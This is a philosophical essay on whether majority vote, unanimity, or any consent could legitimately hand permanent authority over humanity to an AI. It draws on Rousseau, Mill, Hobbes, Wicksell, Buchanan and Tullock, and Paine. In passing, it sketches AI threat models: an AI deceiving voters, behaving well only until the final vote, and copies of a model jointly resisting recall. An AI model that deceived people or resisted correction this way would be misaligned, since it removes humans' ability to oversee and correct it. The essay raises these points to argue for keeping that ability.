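Majority voting is already problematic where the same people always lose, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says has happened to some indigenous peoples within larger societies. Christiano thinks a democracy has weaker authority over such a group even if the majority means well. A single vote for a handover would make its opponents permanent losers. Waldron, following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, distinguishes majority decision from majority rule, in which the winners go on to "liquidate politically" the losing side. A handover would end the winners' political power as well, so a supporter who changed her mind a year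 later would be as powerless as someone who had voted no.

Even Locke, who thought a majority could set up a monarchy, did not think that decision was final. He held that the people kept the power to remove or change their legislature if it betrayed their trust.

Defenders of a vote can reply that ordinary majorities have made irreversible decisions before. Malta became independent in 1964 after about 55% of voters approved a constitution for it, and Scotland could have left the United Kingdom in 2014 on a bare majority. Majorities also approve wars and dams, which are hard to undo. These examples are good evidence against the view that irreversible decisions always need more than a majority. But Maltese voters who opposed the constitution could still vote in the next Maltese election and use that vote to seek closer ties with Britain. Independence changed which electorate had the final say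 over them, whereas a handover would leave no electorate with the final say over anything.

### Supermajorities, repeated votes and entrenched rights

Constitutions already require more than a single ordinary vote for some especially important decisions. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the choice of a voting rule as a tradeoff. The more votes a decision needs, the less likely it is that others will impose something harmful on you, but the more time and bargaining each decision takes. For everyday matters, they thought the best compromise would be somewhere near majority rule. By the same reasoning, a handover should need far more support, because the losing side could be harmed so badly and there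 would be only one decision to bargain over. An emergency would weaken this argument by making delay more harmful.

Requiring a supermajority makes a brief swing in opinion less likely to decide the matter, and it can guard against some shared errors. In the example of the misleading evidence, 60% of voters would support a handover to an untrustworthy AI, so a two-thirds rule would stop it. But the same rule would stop a handover to a trustworthy AI that 60% supported, and an AI that could fool 60% of people might be able to fool 90%. Even a two-thirds rule, in an electorate of six billion adults, could bind two billion people who had voted no.

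Holding two or more votes several years apart before a handover would give new evidence time to appear and people time to reconsider. Sweden's parliament normally has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove the politicians who supported it. The delay would help less against an AI that behaved well only until the final vote. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that there is no single, fixed collective will to discover, and that people need to question any picture of it periodically. That is a reason to keep voting after the handover too. But a later vote would be only a request unless humans could enforce it, and if they could, the arrangement would be delegation.

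Entrenched rights prevent any majority from deciding some matters. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abandon the principle that all state authority comes from the people, which would seem to rule out a permanent handover by amendment. Elsewhere, people could attach a list of protected rights to a handover, including the right to life and the right to have children. This would answer one of the worst fears about a majority vote, that it might authorise AIs to replace people as well as rule them. But entrenched rights work because courts, voters and officials can resist a government that ignores them, and after a handover the AI would be enforcing the limits on its own power.

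### Who gets to vote

If a large majority of Americans voted to give an AI final authority over the whole world, people in Kenya would have no reason to accept the result, however fair the count was. A voting rule cannot settle who should vote, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on that question.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, discuss a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, making the climate better in some countries and worse in others. Even if every American approved, people elsewhere would seem entitled to some influence. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. The philosopher Robert Goodin takes this further than most and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that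 might affect them.

The political scientist Robert Dahl noticed that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects could let Latin Americans vote in United States elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even buying a candy bar might "affect" poor people in South Asia who could have had the money instead. These are serious problems for the principle in general, but they hardly matter for a worldwide handover, which would affect everyone profoundly. A handover would also subject everyone to the AI's decisions, so the main rival principle, that people should have a say in the laws that bind them, would give the same people a vote. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin gives the example of a closed country, like Japan before Commodore Perry's arrival, whose laws neither bind nor affect anyone outside. Both principles give the vote to that country's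 own people, just as both would give it to everyone on the planet in a worldwide handover.

A worldwide electorate would still leave out many people with much at stake. Fung and Gray note that influence could be proportional to how much a decision affects someone. A 20-year-old might then get more votes than an 80-year-old, because she would probably live under the AI much longer. Children would live under it longest and could not vote at all. Arrhenius (2015), in *Democracy for the 21th Century*, describes a "presentist bias" in democracy, in which future generations bear the results of decisions but have no vote on them. People who do not yet exist can't consent, but their absence from the vote is another reason for living voters to be cautious about a decision their descendants could not reverse.

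There is also no institution that could hold such a vote. Goodin (2010) observes in *Global democracy* that people dismiss one person, one vote on a world scale as wildly unrealistic. He adds that countries widened the franchise late in their histories, after they had limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable. A handover by vote would need the worldwide electorate first. A treaty between governments would be more practical, but dictators would then be signing for people who had never chosen them.

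If AIs have interests, the all-affected principle might give them a vote too. They would be voting to increase their own power, but humans would be voting to keep theirs. Goodin notes that people who already have the vote usually resist sharing it, as Britain's middle classes did after they gained it in the nineteenth century. A bigger difficulty, which a reader at Forethought warned about, is that AI voters could be mass-produced. A candidate for office may vote for herself, but only once, whereas a million copies of one model would have a million votes. Because the copies would share the same training and many of the same errors, their votes would add very little to the reliability of the result.

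AIs' votes also could not substitute for human consent. If a handover passed only because AIs voted for it, most of the people giving up authority would not have agreed to it. The proposal to give digital minds the vote would require humans to vote first on admitting them to the electorate. But if digital minds would soon outnumber humans, the vote to admit them would in effect be the vote on the handover, and it would need the same safeguards.

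## The view that every person must agree

Some people think a handover would need every person's consent because it would affect rights that each person holds separately. On this view, nobody can waive another person's rights, so a single refusal would be enough to stop it. Similarly, if twelve people inherit a house and eleven want to give it away, the eleven can give away only their own shares, however fair the vote.

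The argument that every person must agree is very strong against replacement. If one woman refuses to die, other people's agreement to die does not justify killing her, however many billions agree. The argument is weaker against a handover that leaves everyone alive and comfortable, because people hold self-rule in common. To justify an individual veto over such a handover, a defender has to show that political authority also requires each person's agreement.

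### Wolff and Rousseau

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* starts from the claim that people who can reason have a duty to work out for themselves what they ought to do. Wolff calls people who do this autonomous. They may take advice, but they never do something merely because someone told them to. A government with authority claims a right to exactly that kind of obedience. Wolff found only one arrangement in which people could obey a government and stay autonomous. Everyone would vote on every law, and laws would pass only unanimously, so nobody would face a law they had not chosen.

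Unanimous agreement doesn't require people to have the same interests. Wolff imagines a community that unanimously adopts a system of compulsory arbitration. A member who later loses a case has to accept the ruling, because she chose the principles behind it. If every person agreed to the principles on which an AI would settle disputes, its rulings might bind them in the same way. But Wolff also thinks that someone who promises to obey whatever a parliament decides has become its willing subject and is no longer autonomous. People who gave an AI open-ended authority would be in the same position, even if nobody had voted against it.

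Wolff's standard is so demanding that almost no government meets it. He thought a few communities with a shared ideal, such as some Israeli kibbutzim, had met it for a while, but he came to accept philosophical anarchism, the view that the state's authority has no justification. This weakens his argument as a case against a handover in particular, because an advocate could reply that if Wolff is right, AI rule would be no less legitimate than the human governments it replaced.

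Jean-Jacques Rousseau avoids this problem by requiring unanimous consent for only one law, the agreement that founds a political community. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he says this agreement must be unanimous because "no one, under any pretext whatsoever, can make any man subject without his consent". Once the community exists, the majority binds everyone else. A handover looks much more like a founding than like an ordinary law, since it would settle who makes all the later decisions.

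Rousseau does not let refusers veto the contract, though. It remains valid, and they are left out of it as "foreigners among citizens". The founders are unanimous because anyone who disagrees is not a member. This works only if refusers can stay outside, which they could not do if an AI governed the whole planet. Anyone who accepted Rousseau's premise about subjection would then have to let a single refusal stop the handover.

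Rousseau also gives two rules for how large a majority a vote should require. The more serious the question, the closer the vote should be to unanimous. The more urgent it is, the smaller the majority can be, down to a margin of one vote when people have to decide at once. A handover during an arms race would be both serious and urgent, but urgency supports a bare majority only for the part of the decision that cannot wait. It might justify giving an AI emergency powers for a year, while permanent authority could wait until a much larger majority agreed.

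A unanimous result can be a bad sign. Rousseau observes that people who have lost their liberty also vote unanimously, out of fear and flattery. He repeats Tacitus's story about Roman senators under the emperor Otho, who cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that Vitellius would never know what each of them had said if he won. If every voter approved a handover to an AI that was already powerful, it would be reasonable to suspect that some were afraid to refuse.

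### Wicksell's test

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell arrived at unanimity by thinking about taxes. In 1896 he proposed that a parliament should vote on each project together with the taxes that would pay for it (Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*). If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost will always leave everyone better off, so everyone could approve it. Wicksell concluded that a project is not worth doing if no division of its cost wins everyone's approval.

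Suppose a bridge would cost $90 and is worth $50 to Anna, $35 to Ben and nothing to Carl. Its total value, $85, is less than its cost. If each of them has to pay $30, Anna and Ben will still outvote Carl, who will lose $30. Under a unanimity rule, Carl could block the bridge. But if it were worth $80 to Anna, she could pay $60 and Ben $30, and Carl would have no reason to object because he would pay nothing.

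Requiring every person to agree is a useful test for large claims about AI rule. If a handover would create as much value as Bentham's Bulldog expects, there should be more than enough to make every living person better off by her own standards. If many people still refused a generous offer, that would suggest they stood to lose something the advocates had left out.

The test counts only gains to people who can vote, so it leaves out any benefit to future digital minds. It also assumes that some payment could make up for each person's loss, but Zhou would probably refuse at any price. Most of the payment would also have to come after the handover, when nobody could make the AI pay.

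Wicksell expected that requiring unanimity would make people more willing to act together, because nobody would have to fear paying more than they had agreed to. Similarly, people who knew they could block a permanent handover might be much more relaxed about delegating to AI in the meantime.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, Wicksell in practice relaxed the requirement from unanimity to three quarters or seven eighths because full agreement would take too much effort to reach. Under a seven-eighths rule, a handover could go ahead over the objections of about 725 million of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults.

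### The best rule for a grave loss

Buchanan and Tullock built on Wicksell's work. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, explains the choice of a voting rule as a tradeoff between two kinds of cost that a person choosing the rule expects. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions will impose on her, and they reach zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that would harm her. Decision costs are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement, and they rise very steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

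Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as curves without putting numbers on them, but a made-up example can illustrate the model. Let *s* be the required share of votes, so that a decision can overrule at most 1 − *s* of the people. Someone who doesn't know which side she will be on might put her expected external cost at *H* × (1 − *s*), where *H* is the harm of being overruled. Let the decision cost be *B* ÷ (1 − *s*), so that it doubles whenever the share of people who can be overruled halves. The sum of the two costs is smallest when 1 − *s* equals the square root of *B* ÷ *H*.

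| Harm (*H*) as a multiple of *B* | Best required share | Adults the vote could overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2.9 billion |
| 100 | 90% | 580 million |
| 10,000 | 99% | 58 million |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 5.8 million |

A grave and irreversible loss makes *H* very large, which pushes the best rule towards unanimity. In this example the rule never reaches unanimity, because the decision cost becomes infinite when everyone has to agree. Buchanan and Tullock think that may be realistic for large groups. But they say that when a decision restricts basic human or property rights, external costs may stay high until almost everyone has to agree, and decision costs may not matter at all. A rational person might then prefer no collective action to action under a weaker rule.

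The model also includes the danger of delay, since Buchanan and Tullock count the value of agreements that people never reach as a decision cost. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so if the loss from a bad handover and the loss from a missed one are both a thousand times larger than in ordinary politics, the best rule is the same. Someone who wants a near-unanimity rule therefore has to argue that handing over wrongly would be much worse than failing to hand over, which is plausible if people can try again later.

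There is another reason to think the model supports something close to a veto. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock argue for accepting less than unanimity. Like Rae's argument, theirs relies on a long series of decisions, which a handover would not offer. They assume unanimity for choosing the rules of politics. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) defends Buchanan against the charge that he wanted every person to have a veto over all government action. Such a veto would cripple a government, but a handover is a choice about who will make the decisions from then on, so it belongs with the choice of rules.

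In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock consider something like a handover. They note that dictatorship has the lowest decision costs of any rule, and that the case for it is stronger if something can ensure that the dictator stays benevolent. But they add that nobody who thought the dictator's decisions might harm her would rationally agree to it. An AI could in principle meet that objection, but only if everyone had excellent reason to trust it.

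### People who refuse and people who cannot answer

A strict unanimity rule would in practice ban a worldwide handover, and its supporters should probably say so. A few thousand people would probably refuse by mistake. If each adult independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 5,800 would refuse, and the chance that nobody would is about one in 10^2,519. Even if only one refusal were expected worldwide, the chance of complete agreement would be about 37%.

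Many other people could not give an answer. About 2.4 billion people are under 18. More than 50 million have dementia, although many of them can still make decisions in its early stages. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean have had almost no contact with the outside world, and asking for their consent would endanger them because ordinary diseases could kill them. Indian law forbids anyone to approach them, partly for this reason.

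People who cannot consent, such as toddlers, would not block a rule that requires only that nobody objects. But the argument from individual rights requires each person to waive her own rights, and a toddler who has not objected has not waived anything. The usual solution is for a guardian to decide. Parents consent to operations on their children and can move the family to another country, which changes a child's whole life. A parent might say that accepting a benevolent AI government is no different from emigrating to a better-run country.

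But guardians are supposed to act in the child's interests, and courts can overrule them. The United States Supreme Court wrote in 1944 that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children, and courts regularly order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let a mother have her intellectually disabled adult daughter sterilised for non-medical reasons, and held that no court could authorise it on the daughter's behalf. If a guardian cannot give up one person's ability to have children, it is hard to see how guardians could agree to a replacement in which today's children would be the last generation.

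A handover without replacement is harder to judge, since it might be in children's interests. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which means that adults should save certain choices for them until they can choose for themselves. A child whose parents emigrate can return when she grows up, but she could not undo a permanent handover that her parents had accepted. Parents might also have a conflict of interest, because they would enjoy the AI's benefits soonest, while their children would live longest with any mistake.

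Waiting for today's children to grow up would not solve the problem, because more than a hundred million others are born every year. Asking the older children would help. Wolff says that children are responsible for their actions to the extent that their reason has developed, and on that view a 16-year-old's refusal should count for a good deal. For the youngest, unanimity can only mean that every guardian agreed on their behalf and that guardians had the right to accept what they agreed to.

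### Holdouts and the Polish veto

If everyone must agree, each person has a veto they can demand money to give up. Suppose a developer needs ten adjoining plots that would be worth $10 million more together than apart. Each owner can stop the project, so each can demand nearly all of the $10 million, and their demands can total nearly ten times the gain. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn bargainers to get the rewards. The problem would be far worse with billions of veto holders, and a government or company that wanted to stop a handover for its own reasons would need to bribe only one of them. Supporters of the handover would have just as strong a reason to threaten the last person who refused.

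Requiring slightly less than unanimity makes each refusal much less valuable. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners must protest to block a change in land use. One stubborn owner is then likely to accept a reasonable offer, because he may not find enough others to join him. But such a rule also overrides someone who objects on principle and wants no payment.

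The best-known case of individual vetoes was in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had already passed. This right was called the liberum veto, or free veto. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to block reforms. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the entire country among themselves.

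Historians disagree about where the veto came from and how much harm it did. The traditional account traces it to the Polish nobles' attachment to consensus. McKenna's dissertation, *The Curious Evolution of the "Liberum Veto"* (2012), argues instead that nobles first embraced it to defend their liberty against a king pursuing illegal reforms, and that their opponents soon used it for selfish ends. Dalibor Roháč, in *It is by unrule that Poland stands*, thinks the veto is blamed too much for Poland's fall, and that unanimity had advantages in a country so divided by religion. The American politician John C. Calhoun went further, citing Poland as evidence that a government can work when minorities can block its decisions, in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule*.

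The Polish example is good evidence that a veto over everything paralyses a government and attracts bribes, but weaker evidence about a veto over one exceptional decision. A Polish deputy could block the taxes that paid for the army, and the country became defenceless. Someone who blocked a handover would leave every existing government able to act. Removing the veto also did not protect Poland from foreign pressure. In 1793 a session exempt from the veto agreed to surrender a large part of the country under duress from Russia and Prussia.

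### Whose status quo a veto protects

Calhoun wanted vetoes to protect the slaveholding South from a national majority. His example is a warning that requiring unanimity favours the existing arrangement, even if it is terrible. Defenders of the veto can reply that it covers only rights a person really has, so abolition did not need the slaveholders' consent. This is a good reply, but it means people have to settle who has which rights before they can know who has a veto.

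Buchanan and Tullock's example of a smoky factory raises the same problem. They suggest that the neighbours could pay for equipment to clean the smoke, and that everyone, including the factory's owners, could then agree. But this assumes that the factory may pollute until somebody pays it to stop. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owners should pay them. Likewise, a unanimity rule would protect human government while humans are in charge. If a company had already put an AI in charge without asking anyone, the same rule would protect the AI, since one person who liked the arrangement could block any return to human government. Giving everyone a veto therefore makes sense only alongside a rule against seizing power first.

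The same veto would also restrict the companies building superintelligence. If they are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death, they too are endangering other people's rights without permission. This weakens the argument that a handover is the only way out of a dangerous race, because the people in danger never agreed to the race. But the veto has to be limited to grave harms. Driving and flying also put strangers at some risk, and nobody could live under a rule that let any stranger forbid them.

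### Compensation and a narrower veto

In many countries, a court can order the sale of a shared house even if one heir objects, as long as he gets his share of the price. Governments can take land for a railway if they pay for it. But no court will make a man sell a kidney, even at a generous price and to save a life. So compensation can justify overriding some refusals, mainly where money can replace what the person loses. It might justify overriding the refusal of someone whose business would suffer after a handover, but not of someone who would lose her life or her chance to have children.

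This suggests giving each person a veto only over her basic rights. Li, Roland and Xie reach a related result in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*. In their mathematical model of politics, a government's power to persecute people can lead to violent struggles for control of the government. Where a society has little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes that danger. Humanity as a whole has very little cohesion, and people would have strong reasons to fight for control of an AI with final authority over everyone.

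Under a narrow veto, one person could stop any plan that would kill, sterilise or confine her, but not a change in who sets taxes. The hard question is whether the veto should also cover permanently losing any say in government. One argument against covering it is that voters often lose arguments about who should govern, and a single vote rarely changes anything. On the other side, the next government still has to answer to a citizen who loses an election, and we would normally call it a serious wrong to take that standing away from her for life, even if her neighbours had voted to give up theirs.

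## The view that no consent could authorise a permanent handover

Some philosophers would say that even the free agreement of every adult on Earth could not authorise a permanent handover, because self-rule is an inalienable right, which its holder cannot give up even willingly. Someone with such a right can let others act for her, but she cannot give up the ability to take back control. The idea developed largely in arguments about slavery and absolute monarchy, whose defenders often said that people had agreed to them.

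In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman traces the dispute back to Rome. Roman law allowed a free man over twenty to sell himself into slavery, and Roman jurists held that the people had once yielded all their power to the emperor. Medieval lawyers disagreed about whether the people had alienated that power permanently or only delegated it and could take it back. Both sides accepted that the people had consented, so a unanimous vote for a handover would not settle this kind of disagreement.

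### Rousseau and Mill on selling oneself

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if a man may make himself a slave, a whole people may make itself subject to a king. Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* that neither can do so. He argued that a man who gives himself away for nothing is out of his mind, so his act is void. In his view, a people that sells itself to a king gets a bad bargain, because the king lives off his subjects and the peace he offers is worth little by itself. Rousseau compared this peace to that of the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave, who lived peacefully while they waited for him to eat them.

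These two arguments assume that the bargain is bad, but an AI might offer a very good one and support its subjects instead of living off them. Rousseau's other arguments would apply however good the terms were. He says that an agreement with absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other is empty, because the slave can never make a claim against his master. This fits a permanent handover well, because an AI with the final say would also judge whether it had kept its promises.

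Rousseau also argues that someone who gives up all freedom of will stops being a moral agent. This argument applies less well to a handover, since people under AI rule could still choose their work and friends and be responsible for their own behaviour. They would lose responsibility mainly for what humanity did together. Rousseau discusses that kind of loss in a later chapter, *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*. He says that a people can transfer its power but not its will. It can agree with what a ruler wants today, but it cannot sensibly agree in advance with whatever he will want tomorrow.

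Rousseau adds that if a ruler's will always matched the people's, this would be luck, because no skill could guarantee it. AI alignment engineers are trying to develop that skill. If they succeeded, this part of his argument would fail. But people would also have to know that the engineers had succeeded before consenting, because they could not undo the handover later.

John Stuart Mill reaches a similar conclusion in *On Liberty*. He holds that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, yet he agrees that the law should not enforce a contract of slavery. We normally respect a person's choice out of regard for his liberty, and his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself uses one free choice to give up all later ones. After that, his staying with his master is no evidence that he finds slavery bearable,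 because he cannot leave. Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

The point about evidence applies to a handover. People staying under AI rule would suggest that it suited them only if they could end it. If they couldn't, the AI could still poll them, but people have little reason to think hard about an answer that changes nothing, and they might be wary of giving an unwelcome one.

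An advocate of handover could object that slavery is the wrong comparison, because a benevolent AI might leave people freer in their daily lives than they are now. But philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that even a slave whose master lets him do much as he pleases is unfree, because the master could change his mind. People who think freedom means only that nobody interferes with you will find this unconvincing. This disagreement is about what freedom is, so better evidence about the AI would not settle it.

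### Permanent choices that people accept

Mill's argument would rule out too much if it applied to every irreversible choice. A man who has a vasectomy at 35 may regret it at 45, and surgeons cannot always reverse the operation, but most people think he should be allowed to have it. Donating a kidney is even more final, and people admire it.

Mill can accept these choices. The sterilised man has given up one option but can still decide everything else, including whether to adopt, whereas the slave has given up the power to decide. So Mill objects to choices that are both permanent and general. Putting an AI in charge of air traffic forever might be unwise, but it would be more like the vasectomy, while giving it final authority over everything would be more like slavery. Permanent control of the world's nuclear weapons is a harder case, because whoever had that power could probably take the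 others.

Political union is a closer comparison because it involves whole peoples. In 1707 the kingdoms of England and Scotland agreed to unite "for ever after". The United States Supreme Court held in 1869 that Texas had joined an indissoluble union and could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the states. Few people think these unions are void just because their makers meant them to last. Rousseau, however, thought a people destroys itself by submitting to another sovereign.

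But a people that joins a union usually gets a share in the larger government. Scotland gave up its parliament and received 45 seats in the House of Commons. Rousseau's social contract is similar. Each member gives up all his rights to the community but gains the same power over the others that they gain over him. Humans would gain no such power over an AI that had the final say. A joint legislature in which humans kept a lasting share of the votes would be much more like a union, and Mill's argument would not obviously rule it out.

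### Hobbes and Nozick

Thomas Hobbes thought people could give a ruler unlimited authority. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people agreeing with one another to treat a ruler's actions as their own. The ruler makes no promise to them, so he cannot break one. A subject who complains of ill-treatment is complaining about something he himself authorised. Those who voted against the ruler must accept him or remain in a state of war, in which others may kill them without injustice.

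Hobbes wrote soon after the English Civil War and thought even the worst inconveniences of government were slight compared with such a war. He argued that if subjects could depose a ruler for breaking his terms, they would disagree about whether he had broken them, and with no judge above both sides they would end up fighting. People who recommend a handover as the way out of an arms race reason similarly.

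But Hobbes reassures his readers that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's own strength depends on theirs. An AI that ran its factories and armies with machines would not depend on people in this way. Hobbes also says elsewhere in *Leviathan* that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, and that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. So even on his account, people who had authorised an AI could resist a violent replacement.

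Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. He answered, "I believe that it would." The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) defends him against the charge of licensing slavery, arguing that slavery is incompatible with his view of rights as inviolable and that his story about people selling shares in themselves is an allegory for the growth of state power. That reading of the story is reasonable, but his answer about slavery comes from a later chapter and is harder to explain away. Even if Nozick was right, people could sell only themselves, not anyone else.

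*The Libertarian Case for Slavery* (Philmore, 1982) rejects all the usual objections to voluntary slavery. "Philmore" was a pseudonym of Ellerman, who wrote the article as a spoof to push liberals into finding better arguments. Against the objection that a lifetime commitment is invalid, the article cites marriage. It also argues that slavery is less final than suicide, because a slave could break the contract at any time and pay damages. But a slave who can leave by paying damages is really an employee whose contract is expensive to break. The spoof makes slavery look acceptable partly by making it reversible, which a permanent handover would not be.

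Ellerman takes his answer from Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century philosopher who held that people can give up a right only if the transfer can really happen. A man can hand over his shovel but not his judgement, because he will go on believing whatever the evidence suggests to him. Similarly, if a servant knowingly helps his master commit a crime, the law holds both guilty, because the servant never stopped making his own decisions.

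Ellerman accepts that this reasoning would also invalidate ordinary employment contracts, which most people will take as a reason to doubt it. The reasoning also seems weaker against handing over government than against slavery, because people can actually transfer decisions about taxes and treaties to an AI, as they already do to parliaments, even though they cannot transfer their beliefs.

### People not yet born

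Rousseau has another argument, which I<br>

find more persuasive than the one about human nature because it does not depend on whether adults can enslave themselves. Even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, whose liberty belongs to them. An absolute government would therefore need every generation to have the chance to reject it, and a government that people can reject is no longer absolute. Within about forty years of a handover, roughly half the people alive would have been born after the vote.

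Thomas Paine made a similar argument against hereditary monarchy. In 1689 the English Parliament promised that its members and their descendants would obey William and Mary forever, and a century later the politician Edmund Burke cited this promise as still binding. Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could have the power to make such a promise, and that each generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it. He thought that old laws stay in force after their makers die because the living could repeal them and have not done so.

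Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults then alive would be dead in just under 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Today's longer lives would roughly double that figure. Jefferson did not think a right of repeal was enough, because factions and bribery could stop a majority from using it. Madison answered that repeated expiry would make property and government insecure. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may fairly owe something for them.

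Advocates of handover can build on Madison's answer by pointing out that people who refuse a handover also shape their descendants' world, perhaps by leaving them diseases that an AI would have cured. Every choice affects later generations, so Paine's principle cannot plausibly forbid affecting them. But Paine objected to taking away their power to respond. Later generations can clean up a polluted river, and they can still choose a handover if their ancestors refused one, whereas they could not reverse a permanent handover. Paine's principle therefore favours refusal, unless refusing would be just as final, for example because it led to extinction.

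Later generations might approve of AI rule, but their approval would be hard to interpret because they would have grown up under it. Rousseau observed that people born into slavery can lose even the desire to escape. Every society teaches its children to accept it, but AI rulers could shape the education of every child in the world, which no society has ever done.

### If everyone agreed to extinction

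Replacement raises an even more extreme possibility, in which everyone freely decides to have no children and humanity comes to a peaceful end. If that would still be wrong, then even unanimous consent cannot make every choice permissible.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes a contractualist approach, judging an act by whether particular people could reasonably object to it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop people from being born, end civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and distress them. She argues that only the last two count, because only they give an individual grounds for complaint. On her view, a painless extinction that everyone welcomed would therefore wrong nobody. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute her claim that extinction does not wrong the people it prevents from existing,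 a claim they also attribute to the philosopher Johann Frick.

Frick nevertheless thinks there is a reason to keep humanity going, because humanity is valuable for its own sake. Nobody can waive this reason, since it is not a claim that anyone holds. If the owners of the only copy of a great symphony all agreed to burn it, they might do something terrible without wronging anyone.

Whether AI successors could preserve this value depends on what humanity is. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people who use the word simply mean all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body that exists apart from its members. AI successors might be able to continue humanity if what is valuable about it is a tradition of art and science, but they could not if it is a particular kind of animal and the way that animal loves and raises its young.

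In *On becoming extinct* (2002), Lenman argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter exactly when humanity dies out. People want successors for personal reasons. They want others to remember them and value their work, much as they want children. Most people would probably find these reasons strong enough to refuse extinction, but if everyone sincerely stopped wanting successors, Lenman's view would give little reason to object to extinction.

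Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous extinction would wrong the earlier people who sacrificed their lives and livelihoods for posterity. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in peace may have got what he died for if they did. Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes without support that coming into existence can benefit someone. Paine's argument is another problem for Kaczmarek and Beard, because if the dead cannot make the living obey a king, it is hard to see how they could oblige the living to have children.

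On Finneron-Burns's view, the consent of everyone alive might be enough to end humanity but not to bind its descendants to an AI. Extinction by unanimous consent would leave nobody to complain, whereas a permanent handover would bring new people under a ruler they had not chosen and could not remove. Voluntary childlessness also leaves decades for people to change their minds, because it ends in extinction only if today's children also choose to have none when they grow up. Anyone who finds it absurd that extinction could be easier to authorise than AI rule has a reason to accept something like Frick's view, or to doubt that people not yet born can have a veto.

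### Recall and handback

If permanence is the main problem, a right of recall might solve it. Rousseau, in *Of the Social Contract Part 2*, describes government as a commission that the people can limit, change or take back whenever they like. Mill thinks almost all agreements, except those about money, should leave people some way to back out. He cites the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wanted contracts for personal services to bind people only for a limited time. An AI government that people could dismiss, or whose authority expired every 19 years unless they renewed it, would meet most of these objections, but it would be delegation instead of a handover.

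A recall differs from a "handback", in which the AIs decide to return authority to humans, perhaps because an emergency has passed or they have come to distrust their own values. A handback requires the AIs' agreement, just as Hobbes's subjects could remove their monarch only with his permission.

Hobbes lists the powers that a ruler cannot give away without losing the rest, and his list is a good guide to what people would need to keep for a recall to work. A king who gives up his army cannot enforce his courts' judgments, and he cannot keep an army without money to pay for it. Hobbes also includes control over what people are taught. Similarly, humans would need armed forces that did not answer to the AI, and control over the electricity and computer chips it ran on. They would need news from sources other than the AI, or they might never learn that something had gone wrong. They would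 also need a body with the right to decide on a recall, and enough people who remembered how to run a country.

A weaker party may hold a right of recall only for as long as the stronger party allows it. Hobbes calls agreements "but words and breath" when nobody has the force to uphold them. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months in emergencies, and they stepped down. Then Sulla captured Rome with an army loyal to himself and in 82 BC became dictator with no time limit. He later resigned, but only because he chose to. Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life in 44 BC, reportedly criticised Sulla for resigning.

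Yet unequal power does not always make a right worthless. Generals in many countries could overthrow the elected government, but they obey it anyway. Perhaps engineers could build AIs that accepted dismissal just as reliably. But soldiers have families among the civilians, and each soldier can refuse an order to fire on them, whereas copies of a single AI model might all resist a recall at once. Dividing authority among AIs from different developers would reduce this danger, unless the AIs cooperated against humans.

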